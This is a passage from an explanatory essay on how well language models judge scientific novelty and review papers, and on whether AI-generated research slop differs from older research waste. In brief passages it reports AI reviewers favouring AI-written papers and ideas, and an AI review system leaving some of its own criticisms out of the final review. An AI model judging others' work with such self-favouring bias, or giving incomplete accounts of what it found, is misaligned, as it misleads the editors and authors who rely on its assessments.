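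Newer tests give the judge more information. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) collects 1,381 research ideas from ICLR submissions. For each idea, the model gets a description of the problem, the aim and the proposed solution, and the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers. It also gets a rubric that runs from 1, for an idea whose parts all exist already, to 5, for one that may open up new research directions. The model returns a score and a written justification.

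A model could use this material to detect that others had predicted missed appointments before the eye-clinic study. It would probably miss that a receptionist's list does nearly as well, because abstracts seldom mention such comparisons.

### Retrieve, rerank, judge

Most judges have to find the related papers themselves. Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, describe a system that does this in three steps:

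1. Retrieve. GPT-4o turns the idea into search queries for Semantic Scholar. The system also searches for passages that resemble the whole idea, and for papers similar to any that inspired it.
2. Rerank. An embedding model keeps the 100 papers closest in meaning. GPT-4o then ranks them by how well they match the idea's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and application.
3. Judge. GPT-4o compares the idea with the top ten papers and answers "novel" or "not novel", with reasons. Its instructions include 15 examples with experts' verdicts.

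An idea counts as novel if it differs from all ten papers in purpose, mechanism or evaluation, combines these in a new way, or applies them to a new area. This is a low bar, since the eye-clinic model would pass if none of the ten papers was about rural eye clinics, just as it could truthfully be called the first of its kind.

The system got 26 of 32 test ideas right, an accuracy of 0.81, and its agreement coefficient with the experts was 0.59. Calling every idea novel would have got 19 right. Even if the 32 ideas were a random sample, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 65% to 91%. Shahid and colleagues report about 13% higher agreement than an existing system, whose coefficient was 0.52, but that system got 25 ideas right, only one fewer.

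The sample wasn't random either. Most of the ideas came from a single AI generator, and the experts were the paper's first two authors, who had also written the verdicts in the 15 examples. All the systems in the comparison used the same ten papers for each idea, so the 0.81 measures only the judging step.

A separate test with 58 ideas did cover the search. The full system correctly called 90% of them "not novel". When GPT-4o ranked papers by general relevance instead of by the four features, the share fell to 14%, although about eight of the ten papers stayed the same. Presumably one of the other two was often the paper that showed the idea wasn't novel. Zhang and colleagues point out that the 90% isn't an overall accuracy, because none of the 58 ideas was novel.

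### When the search misses the source

In *Navigating Ideation Space*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar weakness in their own system. The system breaks an idea into parts, compares each part with the problems, methods or findings of 259,340 papers, and scores the idea as more novel the further its parts are from their closest matches.

One test idea was to combine conflicting answers to a question by "probabilistic opinion pooling". Experts rated its novelty 5.67 out of 10 because it applied a known technique to a new problem. The system gave it 9.79 because its search had not connected the technique to its usual name in statistics, "linear opinion pooling". A paper that renames an old method could get an inflated novelty score for the same reason.

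Across 93 ideas, the system's scores had a rank correlation of 0.384 with expert ratings. GPT-5 Mini, a small general-purpose model, reached 0.385 without the system's specialized components, and the larger GPT-5.2 reached 0.459.

Liu and colleagues think their result is close to the practical limit, because the experts hardly agreed (an agreement coefficient of 0.24). But they compared the scores with averages of several experts, which are more reliable than one expert's rating. With three experts per idea, the formula for noisy ratings gives a limit of about 0.7, which leaves a lot of room for improvement.

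Another system, *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026), searches the current literature and compares each idea with its closest precedents. It doesn't average over all the papers it finds, because many irrelevant papers could then hide one that had already reported the idea. It also scores the problem's importance, so that a clever method for a trivial problem can't rank highly. Few novelty checkers consider importance, though readers usually care about it more than novelty.

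### Generous scores

Models also tend to rate papers too highly. In *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025), the models' average scores were between 7.5 and 9.0, while human reviewers' medians were between 3 and 7. The models' reported confidence was high whether or not their scores were close to the human scores.

Most models' scores were furthest from human reviewers' scores on the papers the reviewers had rated lowest, which are the ones a filter for slop needs to catch. A conference therefore can't correct the models' inflated scores by subtracting the same number of points from every paper. Some of the disagreement may not be model error, since the models' scores tracked later citations better than they tracked the reviewers' scores. However, a model may have learned from its training data which papers became famous.

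Other models avoid both ends of the scale. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on Schopf and Färber's ideas. The models' ratings were off by about one point on the five-point scale, while answering 3 every time would be off by only 0.86 on average. The best model's macro-F1, an accuracy score out of 100 that weights the five categories equally, was 17.1, compared with about 18.5 for random guessing.

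The test is somewhat unfair to the models. Schopf and Färber averaged the scores that ICLR reviewers gave in 2022 and 2023, sorted the averages into five groups, and wrote the five-point rubric afterwards. The reviewers of a paper in group 1 hadn't necessarily said that every part of it already existed. Still, a model that rarely gives a 1 isn't much use for finding papers with nothing new.

### What thousands of scientists rated

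The largest comparison between AI judges and scientists is *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Scientists seldom proposed null hypotheses, which predict that something has no effect, in their own papers, and all 26 models in the study proposed them even less often. The "no" in the paper's earlier title, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, refers to these hypotheses and not to rejecting papers. The study includes no rejection rate.

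The team invited 112,101 scientists with recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences, and 6,749 took part. That is only about 6%, but they resembled the others in age, output, citations and earlier use of AI. A model extracted the research question and background from each scientist's paper, leaving out the scientist's own hypotheses, and other models then proposed hypotheses. Each scientist rated five of these from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt them. This produced 25,139 sets of ratings.

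Three AI judges then rated the hypotheses with the same rubric. Their ratings correlated with the scientists' at no more than 0.35 on any quality and clustered just above the middle of the scale. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores hardly helped.

Bao and colleagues also tested whether the judges could tell which of two hypotheses a scientist had found more novel:

| Judge | Scoring each hypothesis separately | Comparing the two directly |
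|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 53% |

The low figures for separate scoring probably come from ties, since a judge that gives both hypotheses a 6 hasn't picked the right one. Direct comparison worked better, but paraphrasing the question changed the answers.

The team also trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' ratings. The model picked the more novel hypothesis 69% of the time in biology and 64% in the social sciences. For a human benchmark, the team used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one reviewer scored a paper above another, a different reviewer agreed 61.0% of the time.

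The trained model beat that figure, but this doesn't show that it judges novelty as well as a scientist. The conference reviewers scored whole papers, while the model predicted what authors thought of short hypotheses about their own work. The two papers in a pair also usually had different reviewers, so one harsh reviewer could reverse their order. A fair benchmark would need a second scientist to rate the same hypotheses.

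The survey also defined "novel" narrowly, as adding something to the background the model had received, so a hypothesis already published elsewhere could still score well. Authors rated hypotheses that resembled their own as less novel but were more willing to adopt them. A model trained on their ratings may therefore learn what authors like rather than what a field needs. Still, the results suggest that a model can learn some of this taste, which general-purpose judges mostly lacked.

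### Small changes to the instructions

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested six somewhat newer models. They took ideas from ICLR 2026 papers that reviewers had clearly praised or criticised for originality, and that were also near the top or bottom of their area in overall score. The judges saw only abstracts, without the results. Here are the macro-F1 scores of five of the models on these human-written ideas, with two possible answers this time, "novel" and "not novel":

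| Model | Standard instructions | Without the warning about trivial novelty | With five related abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.7 | 72.4 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.5 | 73.9 | 80.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.4 | 71.6 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 76.6 | 72.6 |

The judge's standard instructions included a warning against giving credit for trivial or incremental changes. Removing this warning made Claude Opus 4.6 worse and GPT-5.4 better, and changed which model ranked first. A developer who tried only one version of the instructions could easily pick the wrong model.

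Judges that compared two ideas could be even less stable. When told that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, but not which was which, they could change their verdict on more than half of the pairs. Their accuracy could shift by over 50 percentage points, with ties counted as wrong.

Giving the models five related abstracts helped some but not others, perhaps because five are too few. More reasoning didn't reliably help either. Two systems built to judge novelty did worse than the cheapest prompt-only judge. Shahid and colleagues' approach was among the specialised systems compared.

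A score of 80 is still well above guessing, but the test was easy. It left out the middling papers on which human reviewers disagree most. The original papers also had much higher overall ratings than the unoriginal ones, so a judge could have done well by recognising good research in general rather than originality.

### A taste for AI ideas

A model that judges another model's work may share its preferences. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers accepted 78% of AI-written papers and 49% of human-written ones. This gap alone doesn't prove bias, because the AI-written papers could have been better.

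*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) found that AI judges rated AI-written research questions as highly novel and strongly preferred them to the questions in real papers, which conflicted with experts' judgements. The judges came closer to the experts when assessing how narrow a question was, meaning how closely it stuck to its source. A question can sound original while making only a small change to a paper the model has just read.

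Sternlicht and colleagues checked some of these disagreements by hand, though with only one judge, a computer science professor. The professor compared 30 pairs, each with one highly rated human idea and one idea from Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing where the ideas came from. Claude Opus 4.6 had misjudged 25 of the pairs. The professor preferred the human idea every time and found none of the AI ideas novel.

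Language models don't always prefer AI ideas, though. When Claude Opus 4.6 judged ideas one at a time, it separated the original human ideas from AI ones (88.9) better than from unoriginal human ones (80.5). Asking whether an idea is novel may therefore be safer than asking which of two is more novel, at least for that model.

AI judges tend to favour longer answers and text like their own, and *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) warns that a higher score for a revised passage isn't evidence that its claims are better supported. In *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, Ananya (2026) reports that automated reviewers can also be misled.

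### AI reviews for a whole conference

An AI reviewer can be useful even if it is a poor judge of novelty. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) cites a comparison in which a system called the Agentic Reviewer agreed with human reviewers about as well (a correlation of 0.42) as they agreed with each other (0.41).

The best field evidence comes from AAAI-26, a large AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the conference added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. The system checked each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then criticised and revised its own draft. The finished review listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no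 score and no recommendation to accept or reject. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

In 5,834 survey responses, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The AI reviews' biggest advantage was in finding technical errors, where they scored 0.67 points higher on a scale from −2 to 2. About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% didn't. Among reviewers and the senior researchers who oversaw them, 47% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a person would have had trouble finding, though 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught.

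These results are impressive, but the survey was voluntary, and authors liked the AI reviews more than reviewers did, perhaps because criticism is easier to accept without a score. Every paper got an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether the AI reviews improved the conference's decisions. Only 14% of the reviewers and senior researchers said the AI review had changed their view of a paper.

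The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. A separate test supports this. Biswas and colleagues had a model plant faults in published papers and counted how many the system found:

| Kind of fault | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Story | 35% | 67% |
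| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |

The full system was better at everything than the same kind of model with a single prompt, but it still missed more than half of the faults in significance. The stage specifically for significance had found 53% of them, so the final review left out some of its criticisms. Keeping them would be an easy improvement.

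## Whether AI research slop differs in kind from earlier research waste

Reviewers approved weak papers long before language models could write them. Medicine has the best record of this because a few statisticians started counting them. Glasziou and Chalmers (2018), in *Research waste is still a scandal*, date the first count to 1966, when a statistician and a medical student, Schor and Karten, read 295 publications in ten popular medical journals and judged that almost 73% of the reports drew invalid conclusions. Complaints about weak research go back further. More than 250 years ago, the Scottish doctor James Lind wrote that he first had to remove "a great deal of rubbish" to review the literature on scurvy.

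The statistician Doug Altman made the problem famous with *The scandal of poor medical research* (1994), an editorial in the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. Its evidence came from earlier studies, which had found wrong methods, small samples and selective reporting throughout the literature. Altman argued that doctors did poor research because they had to publish for their careers, whether or not they knew how to do research, and because "nobody stops them". He called for less research and better research, and suggested that employers stop judging people by their number of publications. In *Medical research—still a scandal* (2014), Smith, who had edited the *BMJ* in 1994, feared that things had got worse since.

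Much of what Altman described was research waste but not research slop, because it was wrong and not merely empty. Research waste is a broader term for research effort that yields little usable knowledge because it is redundant or has poor questions, design or reporting.

### Where the 85% comes from

Chalmers and Glasziou (2009), in *Avoidable waste in the production and reporting of research evidence*, estimated that more than 85% of the investment in medical research is wasted. Many people didn't believe it, so Glasziou and Chalmers (2016), in *Is 85% of health research really “wasted”?*, explained the arithmetic by following 100 projects:

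| Requirement | Share that meet it | Projects left |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody publishes the results in full | 50% | 50 |
| The report is clear and complete enough to use | 50% | 25 |
| The study has no serious, avoidable design flaw | 50% | 12.5 |

waste = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 87.5%

They rounded this down to 85%.

The halves are rough, and some of the evidence in the 2009 paper is slightly more favourable. Researchers eventually published 53% of the studies they had presented as conference abstracts, about 60% of trial reports described the treatment adequately, and 56% of a sample of trials in major journals had properly concealed which patient would get which treatment. With those figures, the waste is still 82%.

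The calculation also assumes that design flaws are as common in published studies as in unpublished ones. If journals favour well-designed studies, the true figure is lower. But even if all 25 published and usable reports came from well-designed studies, 75% of the projects would still have failed at some stage.

A more serious problem is that the estimate treats every failure as a total loss. It counts a trial with a vague description of its treatment as wasted, although Chalmers and Glasziou note that asking the authors and checking references could raise the share of trials with adequate descriptions from 60% to 90%. They later suggested that rescuing unpublished and badly reported studies might recover up to 75% of the waste, but by their own numbers the maximum is 43%. Half of the 100 projects have design flaws that nobody can fix afterwards, so a perfect rescue would raise the number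 of usable projects from 12.5 to 50.

The evidence also comes mainly from clinical trials, while over two-thirds of the money that the British government and charities spent on biomedical research went to basic research. Chalmers and Glasziou thought it reasonable to assume that other research has similar problems, and they may be right. Their estimate of $170 billion wasted a year, which they got by applying 85% to global spending, also assumes that wasted projects cost as much as useful ones.

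These projects are hard to compare with slop, mainly because half of them are wasted because nobody published them. An unpublished study may deprive patients of a useful result, but it doesn't take up any reader's time. The closest thing to slop in the 2009 paper is duplication. More than half of new studies were designed without reference to a systematic review, which is a survey that gathers existing studies on a question by a stated method. When another team asked researchers whose trials had been added to such reviews, only 11 of the 24 who answered had known about the relevant review when they planned their trial.

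### Redundant reviews, sliced papers and nonsense

Researchers have duplicated systematic reviews, which were supposed to prevent duplication. In 2016 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis compared how many of these reviews appeared in PubMed, the main database of medical papers, in 1991 and in 2014. *Insights into systematic reviews and meta-analyses* reports that the yearly number of systematic reviews rose by 2,728%, and that of meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of several studies, by 2,635%. All PubMed items together rose by 153%, according to *Quality of systematic reviews and meta‐analyses in dermatology*.

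Growth in the number of reviews doesn't by itself show redundancy, since medicine started with very few. Chalmers and Glasziou cite an estimate that at least 10,000 reviews would be needed to cover the existing trials, at a time when researchers were publishing about 2,500 a year. Better evidence of redundancy comes from an earlier study by Siontis and colleagues, who found that 65% of overlapping meta-analyses on the same topic included no additional outcomes. *Does TENS Reduce the Intensity of Acute and Chronic Pain?* found 169 reviews and 49 meta-analyses of a single treatment, which sends a mild electric current through the skin. It attributes the repetition to career pressure, the growing number of journals and the low cost of desk-based research. *Definition, harms, and prevention of redundant systematic reviews* adds that people may stop trusting systematic reviews altogether if too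 many pointless ones are published.

Researchers can also get several papers out of one study. By 1981 American scientists were joking about the "least publishable unit", the smallest piece of a result that a journal would accept. The team that tested delayed programming hints could publish one paper on test scores, a second on how frustrated the students felt and a third on the beginners. Each would contain something new, but readers would have to get through three introductions and three descriptions of the same experiment.

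The most extreme case before language models was SCIgen, a program that strings together computer science jargon into nonsense papers with figures and references. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it in 2005 to prove that many conferences accepted papers without proper review, according to Pesquisa FAPESP. Other people then used it to pad their publication lists. Publishers withdrew more than 120 such papers in 2014. Guillaume Cabanac and Cyril Labbé later searched for more, and *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* reports 243 from 19 publishers. Cabanac and Labbé estimated a rate of 75 SCIgen papers per million papers in computing. Publishers had retracted or quietly removed only 19% of the 243.

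SCIgen papers were very rare, and anyone in the field who read a page of one would have noticed that it was nonsense. They mostly show that some conferences published papers without reading them.

### The case for continuity

Altman's explanation from 1994 still fits a lot of AI slop. It would account for the sharper rise in AI-assisted submissions that Gartenberg and colleagues found at business schools that had responded strongly to a publication ranking. They compared 48 such schools with 48 that had similar publication records before the ranking, and leaving out schools in mainland China and Hong Kong gave similar results. The incentive to publish helps explain who submits these papers but not the timing of the rise, because the ranking was already 17 years old when ChatGPT came out.

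The faults are also old. Researchers chose weak baselines and added decorative mathematics years before 2022, and papers from before ChatGPT have many of the disconnected sections that Oh and colleagues count.

In Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle*, Deni Ellis Béchard sees the same pattern in the rest of culture, arguing that every cheap medium has produced a lot of rubbish and some art. Britain's penny ballads and chapbooks, some of them drivel, influenced Shakespeare and Coleridge. By 1908 about 8,000 five-cent cinemas in the United States were showing films non-stop, and low-budget studios later trained directors such as Francis Ford Coppola and Martin Scorsese.

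D'Isa, an Italian novelist and artist, goes further in *The Idea of "AI Slop" Is Slop*, an essay for The Philosophical Salon. D'Isa thinks that most of what people make has always been slop, and that AI only speeds up existing overproduction. Roman workshops turned out standard marble copies of Greek statues, for example, and nineteenth-century Paris produced thousands of skilful, forgettable paintings. If so, we can't judge how good the best work can be from the amount of rubbish.

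This argument is persuasive about art, but research differs in two ways. First, a reviewer may need hours to find out that a paper is empty, whereas a tourist can dismiss an ugly souvenir at a glance. Second, making bad films gave directors practice. A student may learn to do a better paper by writing a dull one by hand, though Altman doubted even that, but probably learns less by having a model write it. Béchard concedes part of the point, noting that the cost of making slop has fallen to nearly zero while it still takes up other people's attention.

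### Rejecting bad papers for being bad

If AI slop is just more bad research, editors don't need a special rule for it. Munger (2026) argues for this approach in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, written after three journals in two months sent Munger largely AI-written papers to review. All three journals required authors to disclose their use of AI, but none of the authors had done so fully, and the editors wouldn't act on Munger's complaints. Munger, who also edits a journal, wants editors to reject such papers before peer review because the prose isn't good enough, without mentioning AI, so nobody has to prove how the author wrote the paper.

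The argument depends on how long each decision takes. Munger guesses that a decision with reviewers takes about 20 times as long as a desk rejection. At that ratio, sending 100 papers to reviewers takes as long as 2,000 desk rejections. Rejecting 75 of them at the desk and sending out the other 25 takes as long as 575.

Prose is a poor criterion for this, however, because an empty paper could pass by being well written while an important result in clumsy English would fail. Judging the content works better but requires more care. Reiter (2026), in *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, reports that TACL, a leading journal on language processing, desk-rejects two-thirds of submissions in some months, and that weak content is one of the accepted reasons. A second editor checks every desk rejection except those for formatting. Reiter reluctantly came to accept desk rejection because of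 the growing number of papers written by language models and by people who only want to improve their CVs.

*The Age of Academic Slop is Upon Us*, by another journal editor, describes the limits of the approach. It reports that a desk rejection rate of 75% kept the extra work small while the slop was easy to recognise, then considers what happens when competent researchers use models to produce large numbers of publishable papers.

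### Cheaper to write, just as slow to read

The best argument that something has changed is about cost. Suppose that a paper used to take 200 hours to write and 6 to review, and that with AI it takes 2 hours to write and still 6 to review:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing one paper | 200 hours | 2 hours |
| Reviewing it | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Papers an author can write in 2,000 hours | 10 | 1,000 |
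| Reviewing those papers | 60 hours | 6,000 hours |

One author working for a year could keep three reviewers busy full-time. Peer review depends on authors reviewing each other's papers for free. If they all did as much reviewing as their own papers required, reviewing would take up 3% of their working time in the first case and 75% in the second.

Nothing this drastic has happened yet. Submissions to *Organization Science* rose by 42% in two years. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the AAAI conference received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. Its programme committee tripled to 28,000 people, so AAAI had more committee members per paper than the year before, though the count doesn't show how experienced they were.

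Still, this is much faster than the long-term trend. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write in *How AI could slow scientific progress* that the number of published papers doubles every 12 years. At that rate, a 42% increase takes about six years. They compare speeding up production to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at the toll booth. Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* that the preprint server arXiv has started to limit how many papers each person can submit.

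AI's reduction in the effort of producing a paper is a difference of degree, because redundant reviews and sliced papers also took little effort compared with the trouble they caused. The reduction could still be large enough to break a review system that relies on volunteers. To find out, journals would need to record how long authors and reviewers spend on each paper, which they rarely do. The outcome also depends on whether AI can reduce the effort of reviewing. AAAI's AI reviews were cheap but missed many problems with papers' significance. If AI reviews get better at catching these problems, the old balance between the effort of writing and reviewing could return.

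Editors can also learn less from how a submission is written, because careful prose no longer suggests a careful author. The bioethics editor Anna Wexler told Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI gives articles "a kind of gloss" when they lack an underlying argument. This too is a difference of degree, since prose was never a reliable guide and authors could always hire an editor. It would matter more if editors' first impressions now predict reviewers' verdicts less well than in 2022, which a journal could check from its records.

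### An editorial and a reply

H. Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, thinks AI is making publishing worse. In the July 2026 editorial *AI in scientific publishing*, Thorp argues that people have to check AI-generated papers so thoroughly that publishing becomes slower and more expensive. Software can flag fake references or altered images, but somebody then has to interpret each report and contact the authors. In *Hating and loving AI in 2026*, Thorp writes that such tools are improving the journal's papers but costing it money.

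Zhao Bin of Fudan University replied eight days later with ten objections, in *批驳Science主编最近对AI认识的10个角度* (Huxiu, 2026). Zhao compares the current problems to those of the early internet and says that Thorp mistakes growing pains for the final result. Zhao blames "publish or perish" and says AI has only exposed it. Zhao also objects that Thorp ignores the work AI saves elsewhere in science and gives no figures, such as how many more papers *Science* now rejects.

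The complaint about figures is fair, although *Organization Science* had already published some in April. The journal's rise in submissions and its need for extra editors support Thorp. Zhao is also right about incentives, but this doesn't show that AI makes no difference. Zhao even writes in the reply that AI has made junk papers over a hundred times more efficient to produce. Zhao gives no data for this either, but if it is true, Thorp has good reason to worry.

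A similar dispute followed an editorial in *Learning, Media and Technology*, a journal that expects more than 2,000 submissions this year. In *What we talk about when we talk about LLM-assisted journal articles*, Belshaw (2026) accuses the journal's editors of blaming individual authors when they should blame the publishing industry and its incentives. Both the authors and the industry can be at fault. A university that stopped counting papers would remove a reason to submit slop, but editors would still have to deal with this month's submissions.

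### One model's mistakes in many papers

When people work independently, they usually make different mistakes. Suppose ten teams each have a 5% chance of choosing a particular bad statistical test. The chance that all ten choose it is about one in ten trillion. If they all ask the same model, and it always gives the same answer, the chance is 5%. A reader who sees ten papers agree would be much too confident in the result.

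Models already seem to spread mistakes this way. James Heathers, who investigates errors in published research, found the same few errors in about 200 papers, according to R&D World. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill report a *Nature* analysis suggesting that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 may contain invalid references generated by AI. American Scientist's *The Vicious Spiral of AI Slop* (2026) describes AI as turning individual misdeeds into "a thriving industrial pipeline". Invented references are false, so they aren't slop by themselves, but an empty phrase or a pointless experiment could spread the same way.

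People share mistakes as well. For years, metric learning researchers copied the same low score for an old method, and many other researchers repeated the same doubtful explanation of batch normalization. Readers could trace those mistakes to their source through citations, but they can't trace the same bad advice that two authors got from a chatbot unless the authors publish their conversations.

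This looks like another difference of degree, with more papers sharing each mistake. A good test would be to compare how often unrelated teams working on similar questions made the same errors before and after 2022. The problem would be smaller if different models made different errors.

### Papers that nobody understands

Authors used to understand their own papers because writing them took so long. Saunders (2026), in *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?*, points out that an author who had spent months on a manuscript usually knew its weak points better than any referee and could answer questions about them. An author who spent two hours on a manuscript may be unable to answer such questions.

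Slop that its own authors don't understand isn't new. Nobody understood the SCIgen papers, because they were meaningless, and many of Altman's doctors didn't understand their own statistics. Good papers that nobody understands do seem to be new. Until recently, a correct proof of a hard theorem was strong evidence that its author knew why the theorem was true. STOC's organisers now expect to receive such proofs from people who couldn't answer questions about them.

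That is a difference in kind, but it mostly concerns papers that do contribute something, and it affects slop indirectly. A reviewer who suspects a paper is empty can ask the author what it adds. A vague answer used to count against the paper, but now it may only mean that a model did the work. STOC's author videos may show how common this is, but authors can rehearse them, so unscripted questions would be a better test. Researchers could ask people who wrote older papers the same kind of questions for comparison.

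### Whether research is getting narrower

AI could also make research more repetitive, even if each paper is sound. Saunders cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which writers got story ideas from AI. The ideas raised the least creative writers to the level of the most creative, who did not benefit, and the AI-assisted stories were more alike. Introductions to linguistics papers also became more uniform when language models rewrote them, but uniform introductions do little harm if the papers' results differ.

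In the largest study of research topics, Qianyue Hao, James Evans and colleagues examined 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 4.6% smaller. One likely reason is that AI works best where there is already plenty of data, so it draws scientists to the same problems. The study provides little evidence about chatbots because it covers decades of AI methods, including many that can't generate text. Scientists also chose whether to use AI, and those who did may already have preferred popular topics.

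AI-written reviews may add to the narrowing. Gartenberg and colleagues counted words about theory, contribution, clarity, data and statistical methods in reviews for their journal, and found that AI-written reviews covered a less varied mix of these topics than human ones. In Times Higher Education's *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, a guest editor describes resigning rather than rejecting a paper on the basis of such reviews. The editor fears that every author will keep receiving model-generated requests for the same structure, theory and methods.

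So far this too is a difference of degree. Researchers crowded into fashionable topics before AI, and reviewers often asked for familiar methods. The most useful evidence would come from comparing equal numbers of papers by the same researchers from before and after they started using chatbots. If the numbers weren't equal, an author who wrote three times as many papers could appear to have broader interests just by publishing more.
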